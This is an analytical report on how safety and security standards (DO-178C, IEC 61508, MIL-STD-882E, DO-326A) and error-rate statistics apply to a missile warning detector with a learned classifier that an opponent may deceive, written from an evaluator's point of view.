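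This evidence is much weaker for a learned detector. A neural network, a common kind of learned software, repeatedly multiplies its inputs by numbers set during training and adds up the results. It runs nearly the same code for every frame, whether the frame shows a missile or a cloud, so a handful of tests could reach full coverage while revealing almost nothing about which scenes produce a high score. The requirements are also less informative, because developers can require the software to detect 99 percent of launches but cannot write detailed requirements that account for each of those numbers. Standards written for machine learning try to fill this gap.

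### Why software gets no failure rate

The FAA's limit of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, not to its software. Under DO-178C, safety engineers cannot treat a software level as a failure rate, so "Level A" does not mean one failure in a billion hours.

Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing of complex or highly integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in, or impractical, because of the number of tests. The alternative is development assurance, the FAA's term for planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their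 errors. This work must be more rigorous when the possible harm is more severe.

The other reason is that a program with a mistake in it fails only when an input reaches the mistake, whereas a computer chip may fail at any moment, whatever data it is processing. Any failure rate for software therefore measures how often such inputs arrive.

Both standards treat software faults as design errors, so the random-fault assumption, that failures occur by chance at a rate someone can estimate, fits only hardware. In a chemical plant or an airliner, the inputs that trigger a design error arrive without anyone intending harm. An opponent trying to deceive a missile warning sensor can search for an input that triggers one and supply it deliberately.

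### Where an opponent appears

The FAA's definitions exclude deliberate acts from the safety assessment. Engineers have to consider how a failure would combine with external events, such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but the term "does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts". Under this rule, designers of a missile warning system would have to consider sunlight reflected from high clouds, the reported cause of the Soviet alarm in 1983, but not the same pattern of light produced deliberately by an opponent. The FAA deals with attackers in a separate process, and the circular lists DO-326 among its related documents.

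The circular's definition of failure also fits deception poorly. A failure is an occurrence after which a component "no longer functions as intended", but a deceived sensor measures what is in front of it and the software processes the measurement as designed. The false report could reasonably be called a malfunction caused by a mistake in the requirements, since the designers intended the detector to report only real missiles. But engineers who follow the circular would have little reason to look for this mistake, because they only have to consider outside conditions that certification standards and precedent have already established.

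MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, applies when a contract requires it and is the most likely of these documents to govern a US missile warning programme. Its original text, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), defines a mishap as one or more events "resulting in unintentional death, injury" or other damage, and a hazard as a condition that could lead to an "unplanned event". The current text is Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

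The word "unintentional" excludes less than the FAA's wording does, because it leaves open whose intention matters. If an opponent fakes an attack and the defenders retaliate against a country that did nothing, one could argue that the deaths were a mishap, because the defenders never meant to kill anyone without cause. A missed detection fits the definition badly even without deception. Somebody fired the missile at the people it kills, so on a plain reading their deaths are intentional and the failure to warn them is a shortfall in military performance. A programme office could reasonably leave such failures to the people who test whether the system works in combat.

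IEC 61508 comes closest to including the opponent. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a critical commentary, collects the relevant clauses of the 2010 edition:

- Clause 1.2(m) limits the scope. The standard does not specify requirements for developing or running "security policies or security services".
- Clause 7.4.2.3 concerns the search for hazards. Analysts must identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find a foreseeable security threat, they should carry out a security threats analysis.
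- Clause 7.5.2.2 concerns the next step. If analysts have identified threats, "a vulnerability analysis should be undertaken in order to specify security requirements".

Clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508-1 requires the search for hazards to include malevolent action ("shall") but only recommends analysing the threat further ("should"). A supplier who considers hostile acts and does no further analysis therefore still meets the requirement. The wording "malevolent or unauthorised action" is broad enough to include a staged scene, which involves no intrusion. A note to the clause recommends checking whether a false activation of the safety function would create a new hazard, as it would for missile warning. An evaluator could use the clause to insist that deception appear in the hazard analysis.

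The notes refer analysts to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems, for guidance on what to do next. The commentary's main criticism is that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to improve or ensure security. The standard recommends two analyses and requires developers to record in the safety manual any security measures they have taken. The commentary compares these clauses with weaknesses that Chatham House had found at nuclear power plants, including unchanged default passwords and staff charging phones from control-room computers, and concludes that the clauses would not eliminate any of them. By contrast, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, a related standard for process plants, requires a security risk assessment and a design that can withstand the risks it identifies.

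This criticism is fair, although its examples all involve someone getting into a system. The commentary's account of how an intruder undermines a safety analysis also applies to deception from outside. Engineers often use experience to estimate how often a hazard occurs. If a reactor overheats by accident once a year, an analysis based on that rate no longer holds when an intruder makes it overheat every day. Likewise, a developer might know from experience how often natural glints resemble a missile plume, but an opponent who can stage such glints controls how often they occur.

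### The third edition of IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. A catalogue entry for the first part of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), records that voting closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

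It will not much change how the series treats attackers. According to the catalogue summary, the series sets no requirements for malevolent action arising from a security risk, except in the hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers elsewhere for security. The 2025 draft added that it was "essential that measures be taken" if an assessment had found a foreseeable cybersecurity risk, but did not specify the measures. *Cybersecurity for safety in IEC 61508-3*, an earlier proposal on a mailing list for safety engineers, went further. It proposed clause-by-clause changes to the software part that would have required developers who had evaluated software as good enough for a given level to show that it remained so despite its vulnerabilities.

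The draft covers learned software in more detail. It sorts artificial intelligence into three classes according to how far existing safety methods can deal with it. The standard applies directly to Class I. It applies to Class II only together with extra requirements from another document, and it provides no route for Class III software, although developers can still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it. A large neural network would probably not qualify for Class I. According to IEC's summary, the new software part also adds requirements on regression testing, the practice of repeating old tests after a change. These requirements would matter for a detector that its developers retrain.

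### A compliant detector that is deceived

Suppose the example detector's computers meet the failure rate for SIL 3, its self-tests find 99 percent of dangerous hardware failures, and its software meets all 71 objectives for Level A. An opponent then stages a heat source that resembles a missile plume closely enough, over enough frames, to push the classifier's score above the threshold. The satellite measures the heat correctly, the link delivers the frames intact, and the software calculates the score as designed, but duty officers still get a false unconfirmed alarm.

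None of the supplier's evidence was wrong:

| Evidence in the file | What it proves | Why it still holds during the deception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate in the SIL 3 band | Hardware seldom fails dangerously | No part has failed |
| 99 percent diagnostic coverage | Self-tests find most hardware failures | There is no failure to find |
| Requirements-based tests | The software does what its requirements describe | The score passed the threshold, so an alarm was the required response |
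| Robustness tests | The software copes with abnormal inputs | Every brightness value is within the normal range |
| Structural coverage | Tests exercised the code | The false scene runs the same code as a real launch |

If an opponent disguises a real launch so that its score stays below the threshold, the software also meets its requirements when it issues no warning.

The safety file is still useful to an evaluator judging resistance to deception. It helps rule out broken hardware and ordinary bugs as explanations when a deception test gives a strange result. DO-178C also requires developers to control versions strictly, so the evaluator can confirm that the software in the test is the same as the software in service.

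The same process could produce evidence about deception if someone wrote a requirement for it. If the supplier added a requirement that the detector reject any heat source whose path no missile could follow, DO-178C would require the developers to trace it into the design and test it. Passing those tests would show that the software rejects impossible paths, but an opponent might still produce a plausible one. Following the standard can show that the software meets its requirements, but whether those requirements cover an opponent's methods depends on how well the analysts anticipated them.

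Engineers often get that choice wrong at the start, when they decide what counts as part of the problem. Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues argue in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* that functional safety standards cover failures and some foreseeable misuse but not intentional abuse, so a product can win approval with security gaps that could cause an accident. They tried a broader approach on vehicles being developed to haul material through an underground mine. Operators above ground could drive some of the vehicles remotely after blasting, while dust and gas still made the tunnels unsafe. The researchers first analysed the hazards under IEC 62061, a machinery standard related to IEC 61508, then repeated the analysis with deliberate misuse included in the system description.

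The second analysis found new hazards "quite easily". The first had missed them because their root causes did not count as failures. This is one case, and the researchers were testing their own method and did not report how many new hazards they found. But an evaluator can easily check a supplier's file for the same mistake by seeing whether the system definition, where the hazard analysis begins, includes an opponent who controls what the sensor detects.

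## Recalculating error rates when an opponent chooses the conditions

A supplier might report that the example detector raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 observation windows, each covering one region for one hour. Even if the count is accurate, this rate is an average over the weather, sunlight and activity that happened to occur during the trial. An opponent will look for the conditions in which the detector does worst, and the evaluator can learn very little about those from the average.

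### Average and worst-case error

These invented figures show how an average of 1 in 1,000 could arise:

| Scene in the window | Share of windows | Chance of a false alarm | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ground, sea and cloud | 99% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Sunlight reflected from high cloud | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.04% |
| Moving heat source that resembles a plume | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |
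| All windows | 100% | | 0.1% |

In symbols, the average is an expectation over scenes:

average error rate = E[e(x)] = Σ P(x) × e(x)

Here x is a scene, P(x) is how often it occurs, and e(x) is the chance that the detector gets it wrong. Against an opponent, the evaluator needs a maximum instead:

worst-case error rate = max e(x), over every scene x that the opponent can produce

If the opponent can stage the moving heat source, the worst-case rate is 50 percent, which is 500 times the average. The formula no longer includes P(x), so the rarity of such scenes in nature doesn't lower this rate. The result depends on which scenes the opponent can produce, and the supplier's trial contains no information about that.

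*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes sorting test cases into classes of conditions and re-weighting the results by how often each class is expected to occur in use. If the plume-like heat source appeared in 10 percent of windows instead of 0.1 percent, the same detector would have a false alarm rate of about 5 percent. An opponent who stages scenes changes these weights, and could put nearly all the weight on the class where the detector performs worst.

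An opponent usually controls only some of the conditions. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) gives the standard formula for that case, an expectation of a maximum. It finds the error under the opponent's worst permitted change to each naturally occurring input, then averages over those inputs. For the example detector, the clouds and the angle of the sun vary naturally, and the opponent supplies the heat source. But an opponent who can wait for a suitable day also chooses the clouds, so the plain maximum is closer to the true error rate.

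### What a run of clean trials proves

Under the 3/n rule for software that has run without failures, 3,000 windows without a false alarm give 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean windows in a row would be only about 5 percent (0.999 to the power of 3,000). *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives 4,600 clean windows as the number needed for 99 percent confidence in the same bound.

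The bound applies only to the distribution of conditions in the trial. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have an "identical" distribution, not just a similar one. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never appears in the operating records, so a customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will see failures that could not have been predicted from the records. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended, a problem that no amount of failure-free operation without a jammer would have revealed.

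A scene that occurs naturally in 1 of 10,000 windows has about a 74 percent chance of never appearing in a trial of 3,000. The detector could fail on that scene every time and still pass the trial. Such a failure would barely affect the natural false alarm rate, because the scene is so rare, but an opponent who can produce the scene could cause false alarms at will.

The windows also have to be independent of each other. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) count only one video frame for every one to ten metres a self-driving car travels, because consecutive frames are so alike. A trial of the satellite over 3,000 consecutive hours would last 125 days. If it started on 1 May, it would end in early September and miss the late-September lighting that reportedly caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

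Researchers have found ways to cut the number of trials, but the results still depend on the distribution of inputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a method that samples only the region of inputs where failures remain possible. If that region accounts for 1 percent of normal use, the method needs about a hundredth of the runs. The analysis assumes that testers know the operating distribution exactly, but nobody knows an opponent's plans that well.

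Testers also cannot use clean windows to estimate missed detections, because those windows contain no missiles. To show with 95 percent confidence that the detector catches 99 launches out of 100 in time, they would need about 300 launches without a miss. Those launches would again have to resemble the ones in a real attack.

### Two sensors and the beta factor

If the satellite and the radar each give a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 windows, and their errors are independent, both give a false alarm in 1 of 1,000,000 windows.

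Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, call claims of this kind about separately written software "rarely (if ever) correct". Two sensors may share a power supply, a timing signal, a maintenance team or a mistaken assumption in their software. Safety engineers represent this with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its partner. They split the failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. If 5 percent of each sensor's false alarms have a shared cause, the chance of a joint false alarm is:

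0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

This is about 5 in 100,000, or roughly fifty times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared part.

The 5 percent is a guess, and real values are hard to find. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) explains that IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions covering eight groups of defences, and that engineers convert the score into a value for β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) instead reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggested values of 11 to 20 percent for various kinds of equipment, for which an industry handbook had given 5 to 7 percent. For fire detectors, including flame detectors, it suggested 15 percent. With that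 value, the two sensors would give a joint false alarm in about 15 of 100,000 windows.

Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, argues the opposite, that IEC's method often gives estimates that are too cautious. The two findings are compatible, because Hauge and colleagues compared their data with the handbook's values rather than with IEC's checklist. Neither studied a pairing like a satellite and a radar, which have much less in common than two flame detectors on the same installation. More data may not settle the matter soon. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that dependence between channels is hard to estimate because the failures are rare.

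The beta factor doesn't cover deception. IEC describes its method as quantifying "hardware-related" common cause failures, and its checklist of defences includes separating cables, training staff and testing for heat and vibration. The possibility that an opponent plans to deceive both sensors has to be added to the calculation separately.

Suppose an opponent tries to cause a false alarm once in 10,000 windows, or about once every 14 months. The opponent uses a separate trick on each of the two sensors, and each trick works half the time, independently of the other. Both tricks work in 1 of 4 attempts on average, so deception adds 0.0001 × 0.25 false alarms per window, or 2.5 per 100,000 windows.

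| Source of the joint false alarm | Calculation | Per 100,000 windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents, fully independent | 0.001 × 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Accidents, β = 5% | 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² | 5.1 |
| Accidents, β = 15% | 0.15 × 0.001 + (0.85 × 0.001)² | 15.1 |
| Deception, separate tricks | 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Deception, one cause for both sensors | 0.0001 × 0.5 | 5 |

With β at 5 percent, accidents and separate tricks together give about 7.6 joint false alarms per 100,000 windows. At this setting, 250 in 1,000 deception attempts reach radar confirmation, although the claim for the example detector was fewer than 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who looked only at the total number of false alarms might miss this and conclude that deception is the smaller problem.

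### One cause that fools both sensors

In the last row of the table, a single cause fools both sensors or neither. The chance of fooling both in one attempt is then 1 in 2, compared with 1 in 4 if the sensors are fooled independently, and the second sensor adds no protection. Between these extremes, the chance is the product of the separate chances plus the covariance of the two outcomes, which measures how far the same attempts tend to fool both sensors. If each sensor is fooled half the time and the correlation is 0.6, the chance is 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 40 percent.

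A harmless rocket is probably the simplest cause of this kind. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 had a hot plume and a solid body, so a satellite with a view of it and a radar could each have detected it without malfunctioning. In general, a cause that produces both physical effects defeats the reasoning behind dual phenomenology, and more accurate measurements from either sensor wouldn't necessarily help.

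Most of the experimental evidence comes from self-driving cars. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), researchers have used single objects to fool a camera and a lidar (a laser rangefinder) together, and in one later study a camera, a lidar and a radar. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that uses a separate false signal for each sensor, timed so that both report the same non-existent object. Its experiments fed the software simulated sensor outputs and left physical reproduction for later, so they tested how the software combined the data, not whether anyone could produce the signals. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, found relatively little research on attacks that exploit this combining step. These results show that sensors can agree and still be wrong, but a car's sensors view a nearby object from almost the same place. Deceiving a satellite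 and a distant radar together would be much harder without a real rocket.

Learned software may add another source of dependence between errors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs, and compared when they made mistakes. When both networks learned from the same data, the correlation between their errors was above 0.7. Separate training data lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs, while changing the design of one network made almost no difference. A special training method could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Showing the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to represent different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently but still left it too high to treat the networks as independent.

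For small error rates, the joint rate is approximately the correlation times the individual rate, plus the square of the individual rate. At a correlation of 0.6, two sensors that each give a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 windows would do so together in about 6 of 10,000. These were preliminary experiments on simple images, and the networks made mistakes far more often than a warning system could be allowed to, so the 0.6 shouldn't be applied to missile warning. The effect of the training data is still concerning, because a satellite classifier and a radar classifier may both learn from recordings of the same few launches.

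The supplier might hope to reduce testing by examining each sensor separately. To show directly that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts fool both sensors, testers need about 3,000 attempts with no success. If the sensors are independent, testers need only show that each is fooled less than 3.2 percent of the time, since 0.032 × 0.032 is about 0.001. That takes about 117 failed attempts per sensor, including an allowance for making two claims at once. But Gottschalk and colleagues point out that showing the correlation is low enough to justify separate testing takes roughly as many trials as testing the whole system. In this example that means around 3,000 joint attempts, so separate testing saves nothing unless there is other good evidence of independence.

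### Attempts concentrated in a crisis

One attempt per 10,000 windows is about nine attempts in ten years, but an opponent has no reason to space them evenly. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, note that an adversary can cause an accident "at a time of his choosing" by making a majority of redundant channels agree on an unsafe action.

Suppose the opponent makes all nine attempts during a three-day crisis, which has 72 windows. If each attempt uses separate tricks that succeed together 1 time in 4, the chance of at least one confirmed false alarm is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92 percent. With β at 5 percent, the chance that an accident causes one in the same three days is about 0.4 percent. The ten-year average for deception is still about 2.5 in 100,000 windows, the same as if the attempts had been spread over the ten years.

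This calculation treats the nine attempts as independent, but if they all use the same trick, they may all succeed or all fail. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that computer intruders who discover a security hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. A yearly average hides both kinds of clustering, and it gives a false alarm in a calm period the same weight as one during a war scare. The evaluator should therefore ask for the chance of a confirmed false alarm during a crisis of stated length, given a stated number of attempts.

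### Designing for the worst permitted opponent

If averages are unreliable, designers can aim to make the worst case as good as possible. This approach is called minimax:

choose the detector that minimises max e(attack), over all permitted attacks

"Permitted" means within the claim's limits on the opponent's resources and access. Without these limits, the maximum would be useless, because an opponent with unlimited resources and access could fool any detector.

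Minimax can favour a different detector from the one with the lower average miss rate. Suppose detector A misses 1 percent of ordinary launches and 40 percent of launches with the best permitted disguise, while detector B misses 3 percent and 10 percent. Minimax favours B because its worst miss rate is lower. A has the lower average miss rate only if fewer than about 6 percent of launches are disguised. An opponent with a good disguise would presumably use it on every missile in an attack, so B looks like the better choice for strategic warning, even though it misses more routine test launches.

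Critics object that minimax is too pessimistic. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* lists its costs, including worse performance on ordinary inputs, and notes that the maximum is hard to compute for neural networks. That difficulty can also make a minimax estimate too optimistic, because testers may not find the worst attack. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) argues that an adversary who searches every possible change "may be too strong and unnatural". This is a reasonable doubt in missile warning, where an opponent seldom sees how the detector responded and can't physically produce every heat pattern that a computer can generate.

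One compromise is to require the detector to resist most changes instead of all of them. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* proposed this, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, presents it as a balance between brittle average-case training and overly conservative worst-case training. But an opponent needs only one change that still works. *Position* (2024) argues that worst-case measures may be more realistic for security, because an attacker would probably keep exploiting any vulnerability. It is sensible to average error rates over conditions the opponent can't control, such as wind and cloud on a fixed date, and to take the worst case over those the opponent can.

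### Rates for a stated class of attack

The two-sensor calculation multiplied two quantities of very different quality:

rate of successful deception = rate of attempts × chance of success per attempt

Ladkin's objection to assigning probabilities to attacks applies to the rate of attempts, which was made up here, but not to the chance that an attempt succeeds, which testers can measure. Littlewood and Strigini defend using probability for attacks because the owner of a system is uncertain about them, whatever the attacker knows. But they concede that statistical extrapolation is "close to impossible" for one-off attacks by hostile governments. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* likewise found that trees of event probabilities are not enough on their own to model terrorism, because terrorists are intelligent adversaries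 who make decisions to achieve their aims.

Gashi and colleagues suggest that designers study how likely attackers are to gain the ability to cause harm if they pursue it, and leave the question of when attackers might strike to intelligence about their intentions and resources. Nuclear facilities already take a similar approach. The IAEA's *Nuclear security assessment methodologies for regulated facilities* (2019) describes tools for judging whether protection is effective against a design basis threat, which the state defines in advance.

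The supplier of the example detector would replace the single error rate with several conditional ones. It would report the chance of a confirmed false alarm given a staged heat source, given a spoofed radar, and given a harmless rocket visible to both sensors, with separate figures for disguised launches. The evaluator could then look at the worst category instead of the average. Littlewood and Strigini also recommend measuring intrusion detectors by category of attack, because attackers control the mix of attacks.

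A conditional rate is still an average within its category. If testers try 300 variations of a staged heat source, and three fool the detector every time and the rest never do, the rate for the category is 1 percent, but an opponent who finds one of the three will succeed every time. Littlewood and Strigini's remedy is to divide the categories until at least one of the two detectors has a nearly constant error rate within each. Multiplying the two rates within a category is then justified, provided nothing else links the detectors' errors. Each new category needs its own trials. Where testers can't divide a category further, they should report the error rate for the most successful variation alongside the average.

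## Whether DO-326A covers a deceived sensor

Civil aviation has a separate process for deliberate attacks, described in DO-326A. A supplier who has followed it can provide a second file alongside the safety file, showing that the developers looked for hostile acts and protected the system against them. The process applies only to intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI), so the file's value as evidence about deception depends on what that term includes. The definition clearly covers breaking into the software and clearly excludes jamming a radar, but it is unclear whether it covers a forged signal or a false scene.

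DO-326A, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014), is meant for airliners with more than 19 passenger seats. A military customer who wanted to apply it to missile warning would have to require it in the contract and read "warning system" wherever the text has "aircraft".

### How the process works

EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes DO-326A as ED-202A. The document sets out what developers must do and show, for use alongside DO-178C and other safety guidance. It has two companions: DO-356A, *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), which provides methods, and DO-355, which covers aircraft already in service.

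FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed rule that would write the same duties into US regulations, describes most of the steps. For the example detector, they would look something like this:

1. The developers list the assets, meaning whatever an attacker might want to reach or alter, and the threat conditions, meaning the harmful results an attack could have. The assets would include the satellite frames, the classifier, the detection threshold and the alarm messages. One threat condition would be a confirmed alarm when there is no missile.
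2. They carry out a security risk assessment. For each threat condition, they judge how severe the effect would be and how likely somebody is to exploit the weakness behind it.
3. They protect the system where the risk is too high, using one or more layers of technical barriers or controls on how people work. They might encrypt the link from the satellite and make the ground computer reject any software update without a valid digital signature.
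4. They show that the protection is effective. According to GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from July, an aircraft manufacturer assembles a prototype and tests whether the protections work as intended. The FAA approves the test plans and reviews the results.
5. They write instructions for maintaining the protection in service.

The likelihood in step 2 is open to Ladkin's objection that attacks have no stable probability, but developers can still rank attacks by how hard they would be to carry out. Not every threat needs the same attention. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* (2025), a parallel document for small aeroplanes, requires developers to address threat conditions that could cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure, and a false warning of nuclear attack would easily qualify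 as one.

A complete file would be good evidence that an outsider can't easily change the detection threshold or insert fake frames into the link. It is less clear what the file would prove about a staged heat source. The FAA expects a design to prevent unauthorized access, malicious changes to the equipment and "adverse impacts" on it. An opponent who stages a heat source gains no access and changes no equipment, but a false alarm is arguably an adverse impact.

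### The wording of the definition

Under DO-326A, an IUEI starts with a human action that could affect the aircraft. The effect must come from an unauthorized act, such as access, use, disruption or modification, involving electronic information or "electronic aircraft system interfaces". Related documents, including the first edition of DO-356, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2014, replaced by the 2018 edition), use similar wording but differ in the examples they include and exclude.

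| Document | Explicitly included | Explicitly excluded | Treatment of GPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DO-326A (2014) | Malware, "logical effects" of external systems | Physical attacks, electromagnetic jamming | Leaves out GPS and other nationally managed services |
| DO-356 (2014) | Malware, forged data, access by other systems | Physical attacks | Leaves out the same services |
| DO-356A (2018) | Malware, forged data, effects of external systems | Physical attacks, electromagnetic disturbance | No mention in its scope statement |
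| FAA proposal (2024) | Malware, effects of external systems | Physical attacks, electromagnetic jamming | Lists GPS digital data as a source of vulnerability |

The words "forged data" seem to cover spoofing. But the first edition of DO-356 used them and still excluded GPS, so they apparently weren't meant to cover GPS spoofing. This is uncertain, because the exclusion is for services that national agencies manage, and a forged GPS signal doesn't come from the service. A regulator could leave the security of the satellites to the US government and still hold the manufacturer responsible for which signals the aircraft accepts.

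"Electromagnetic disturbance" covers more than jamming. Taken literally, it would exclude every forged radar echo and every false infrared scene, since both reach the sensor as electromagnetic radiation. But engineers usually use the phrase for energy that stops equipment from working properly, and a good forgery leaves the receiver working normally.

The FAA's proposal provides the best textual support for including spoofing. It names ten sources of vulnerability, including maintenance laptops, USB devices, wireless sensors and the digital data from GPS. The word "digital" may limit which kinds of spoofing are covered. A GPS receiver works out its position from messages broadcast by several satellites, each giving the satellite's position and the time, and from how long each message took to arrive. Someone who rebroadcasts genuine signals changes the arrival times without altering any digital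 data. An infrared sensor receives only light, with no message, so it is even further from the FAA's example.

### Later editions and the unfinished US rule

The newer edition doesn't appear to settle the question. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), known as ED-202B in Europe and DO-326B in the United States, supersedes ED-202A. EUROCAE lists three main changes: a better discussion of the security process, a better discussion of how to analyse the impact of design changes, and a questionnaire for that analysis. The questionnaire could help when developers retrain a detector, but EUROCAE lists no change to the definition of IUEI.

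In July 2026, EUROCAE published ER-042, a clarification document identical to RTCA's RR-003. According to Papageorgiou's notice, *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (2026), it answers industry questions about applying DO-326B and DO-356A and includes discussion papers on the more complex topics. The notice doesn't mention spoofing, so an evaluator should check ER-042 itself before accepting a supplier's interpretation. Papageorgiou also points out that EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance recognises the A editions, so a supplier may still be working to the 2014 text.

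The American rule has taken much longer than the European one. Since the Boeing 787, the FAA has handled cybersecurity through special conditions, which are rules for one design. It issued 68 of them from 2013 to 2022. An advisory group recommended a general rule in 2016. EASA adopted its version in July 2020 and applied it to small aeroplanes and helicopters as well as airliners. The FAA's work stalled for several years until manufacturers appealed to Congress, according to AIN's *Cybersecurity Takes Step Forward* (2025). Its proposal of August 2024 covers only large aeroplanes, engines and propellers.

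The FAA's proposed rule had not been finalized by mid-2026. On 1 June, the FAA published new special conditions for a modified Boeing 757, and Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) noted that the agency had not yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval. In July, GAO still described what the rule would do "if finalized". A supplier therefore can't cite the proposal's list of vulnerabilities as a binding requirement, and the FAA could change the wording before it adopts the rule.

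### The five routes under the definition

An opponent could deceive the example detector by five routes, which fit the definition to very different degrees. Two of the routes need to be split because their variants fit it differently.

| Route | Attack on the example detector | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False or altered scene | A staged heat source or a disguised plume | Disputed | The opponent has no access to the system, but the scene enters through its sensor |
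| Forged or jammed signal | Jamming the radar or dazzling the satellite | Excluded | DO-326A excludes jamming, and DO-356A excludes electromagnetic disturbance |
| Forged or jammed signal | A forged radar echo | Disputed | The echo carries false information, but it arrives as electromagnetic radiation |
| Forged data on a link | Altered frames or alarm messages | Covered | Someone modifies electronic information without authorization |
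| Intrusion into the software | A changed threshold or classifier | Covered | This is unauthorized access, often with malware |
| Poisoned training data | Tampering with stored examples | Covered | Someone modifies electronic information without authorization |
| Poisoned training data | Misleading missile tests | Excluded | A country needs no authorization to test its own missiles |

Even for the attacks it covers, DO-326A has other exclusions that matter more for a ground system than for an airliner. It doesn't address the security of airports, airlines and air traffic services, including their ground control facilities and data centres. The example classifier runs on the ground in the customer's facility, so a supplier could argue, by analogy, that the customer is responsible for keeping intruders out of the building and its network.

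The same argument could apply to links that a government operates, since DO-326A leaves out air traffic control communications. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a separate report from September with the same main title, found that text messages between controllers and pilots can be intercepted and spoofed because their authentication and encryption are limited. An attacker could, for example, send a pilot a false message cancelling a clearance. The evaluator should ask which organisation is responsible for each link and each building, and whether it has its own evidence.

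### Whether a sensor's view is an interface

Whether DO-326A covers the two disputed attacks depends on whether "interface" includes the part of a sensor that receives outside signals, such as an antenna or a lens.

On one reading, DO-326A covers a deceived sensor. The definition covers unauthorized use of an interface, and someone who sends a forged echo into a radar's antenna is using the antenna without permission to put false information into the system. DO-326A also includes the logical effects of external systems, which fits a signal that a receiver decodes normally but gets a wrong answer from. The exclusion of jamming also supports this reading, because the drafters would have had little reason to exclude jamming by name if nothing that arrived through an antenna counted as an interaction.

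The opposing reading treats a false scene as part of the environment, which a sensor is built to observe. An infrared satellite can have a whole hemisphere in view, and nobody needs its owner's permission to light a fire or launch a rocket there, so it is hard to identify what the opponent did without authorization. Digital signatures don't help, because the frame is a genuine recording of the scene. On this view, a detector that can't handle a strange scene has a performance problem, which should be addressed with its other requirements.

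The environment reading is reasonable, but it can leave nobody responsible for staged glare. The FAA's safety circular already keeps deliberate acts out of the safety file, and a team that adopted this reading would leave staged glare out of the security file too.

One possible test is whether the sensor is designed to receive signals from a particular source. A GPS receiver is designed to receive signals from particular satellites, and a radar to receive echoes of its own pulses. A forger imitates that source, so "unauthorized" has a clear meaning and designers have something to check the signal against. An infrared satellite has no such source because it detects heat from anywhere. By this test, there is a fair case that DO-326A covers a forged radar echo, but only a weak case that it covers a staged heat source. The documents don't contain this test, however, and a supplier could defend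 drawing the line elsewhere.

The evaluator can check the security risk assessment without settling the dispute over wording. If the assessment contains a threat condition in which the opponent supplies the scene or signal, the evaluator can look up which protection the supplier chose and how testers tried to defeat it. If it contains no such condition, the file has no evidence on the matter, whatever the definition means.

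### GPS spoofing of airliners

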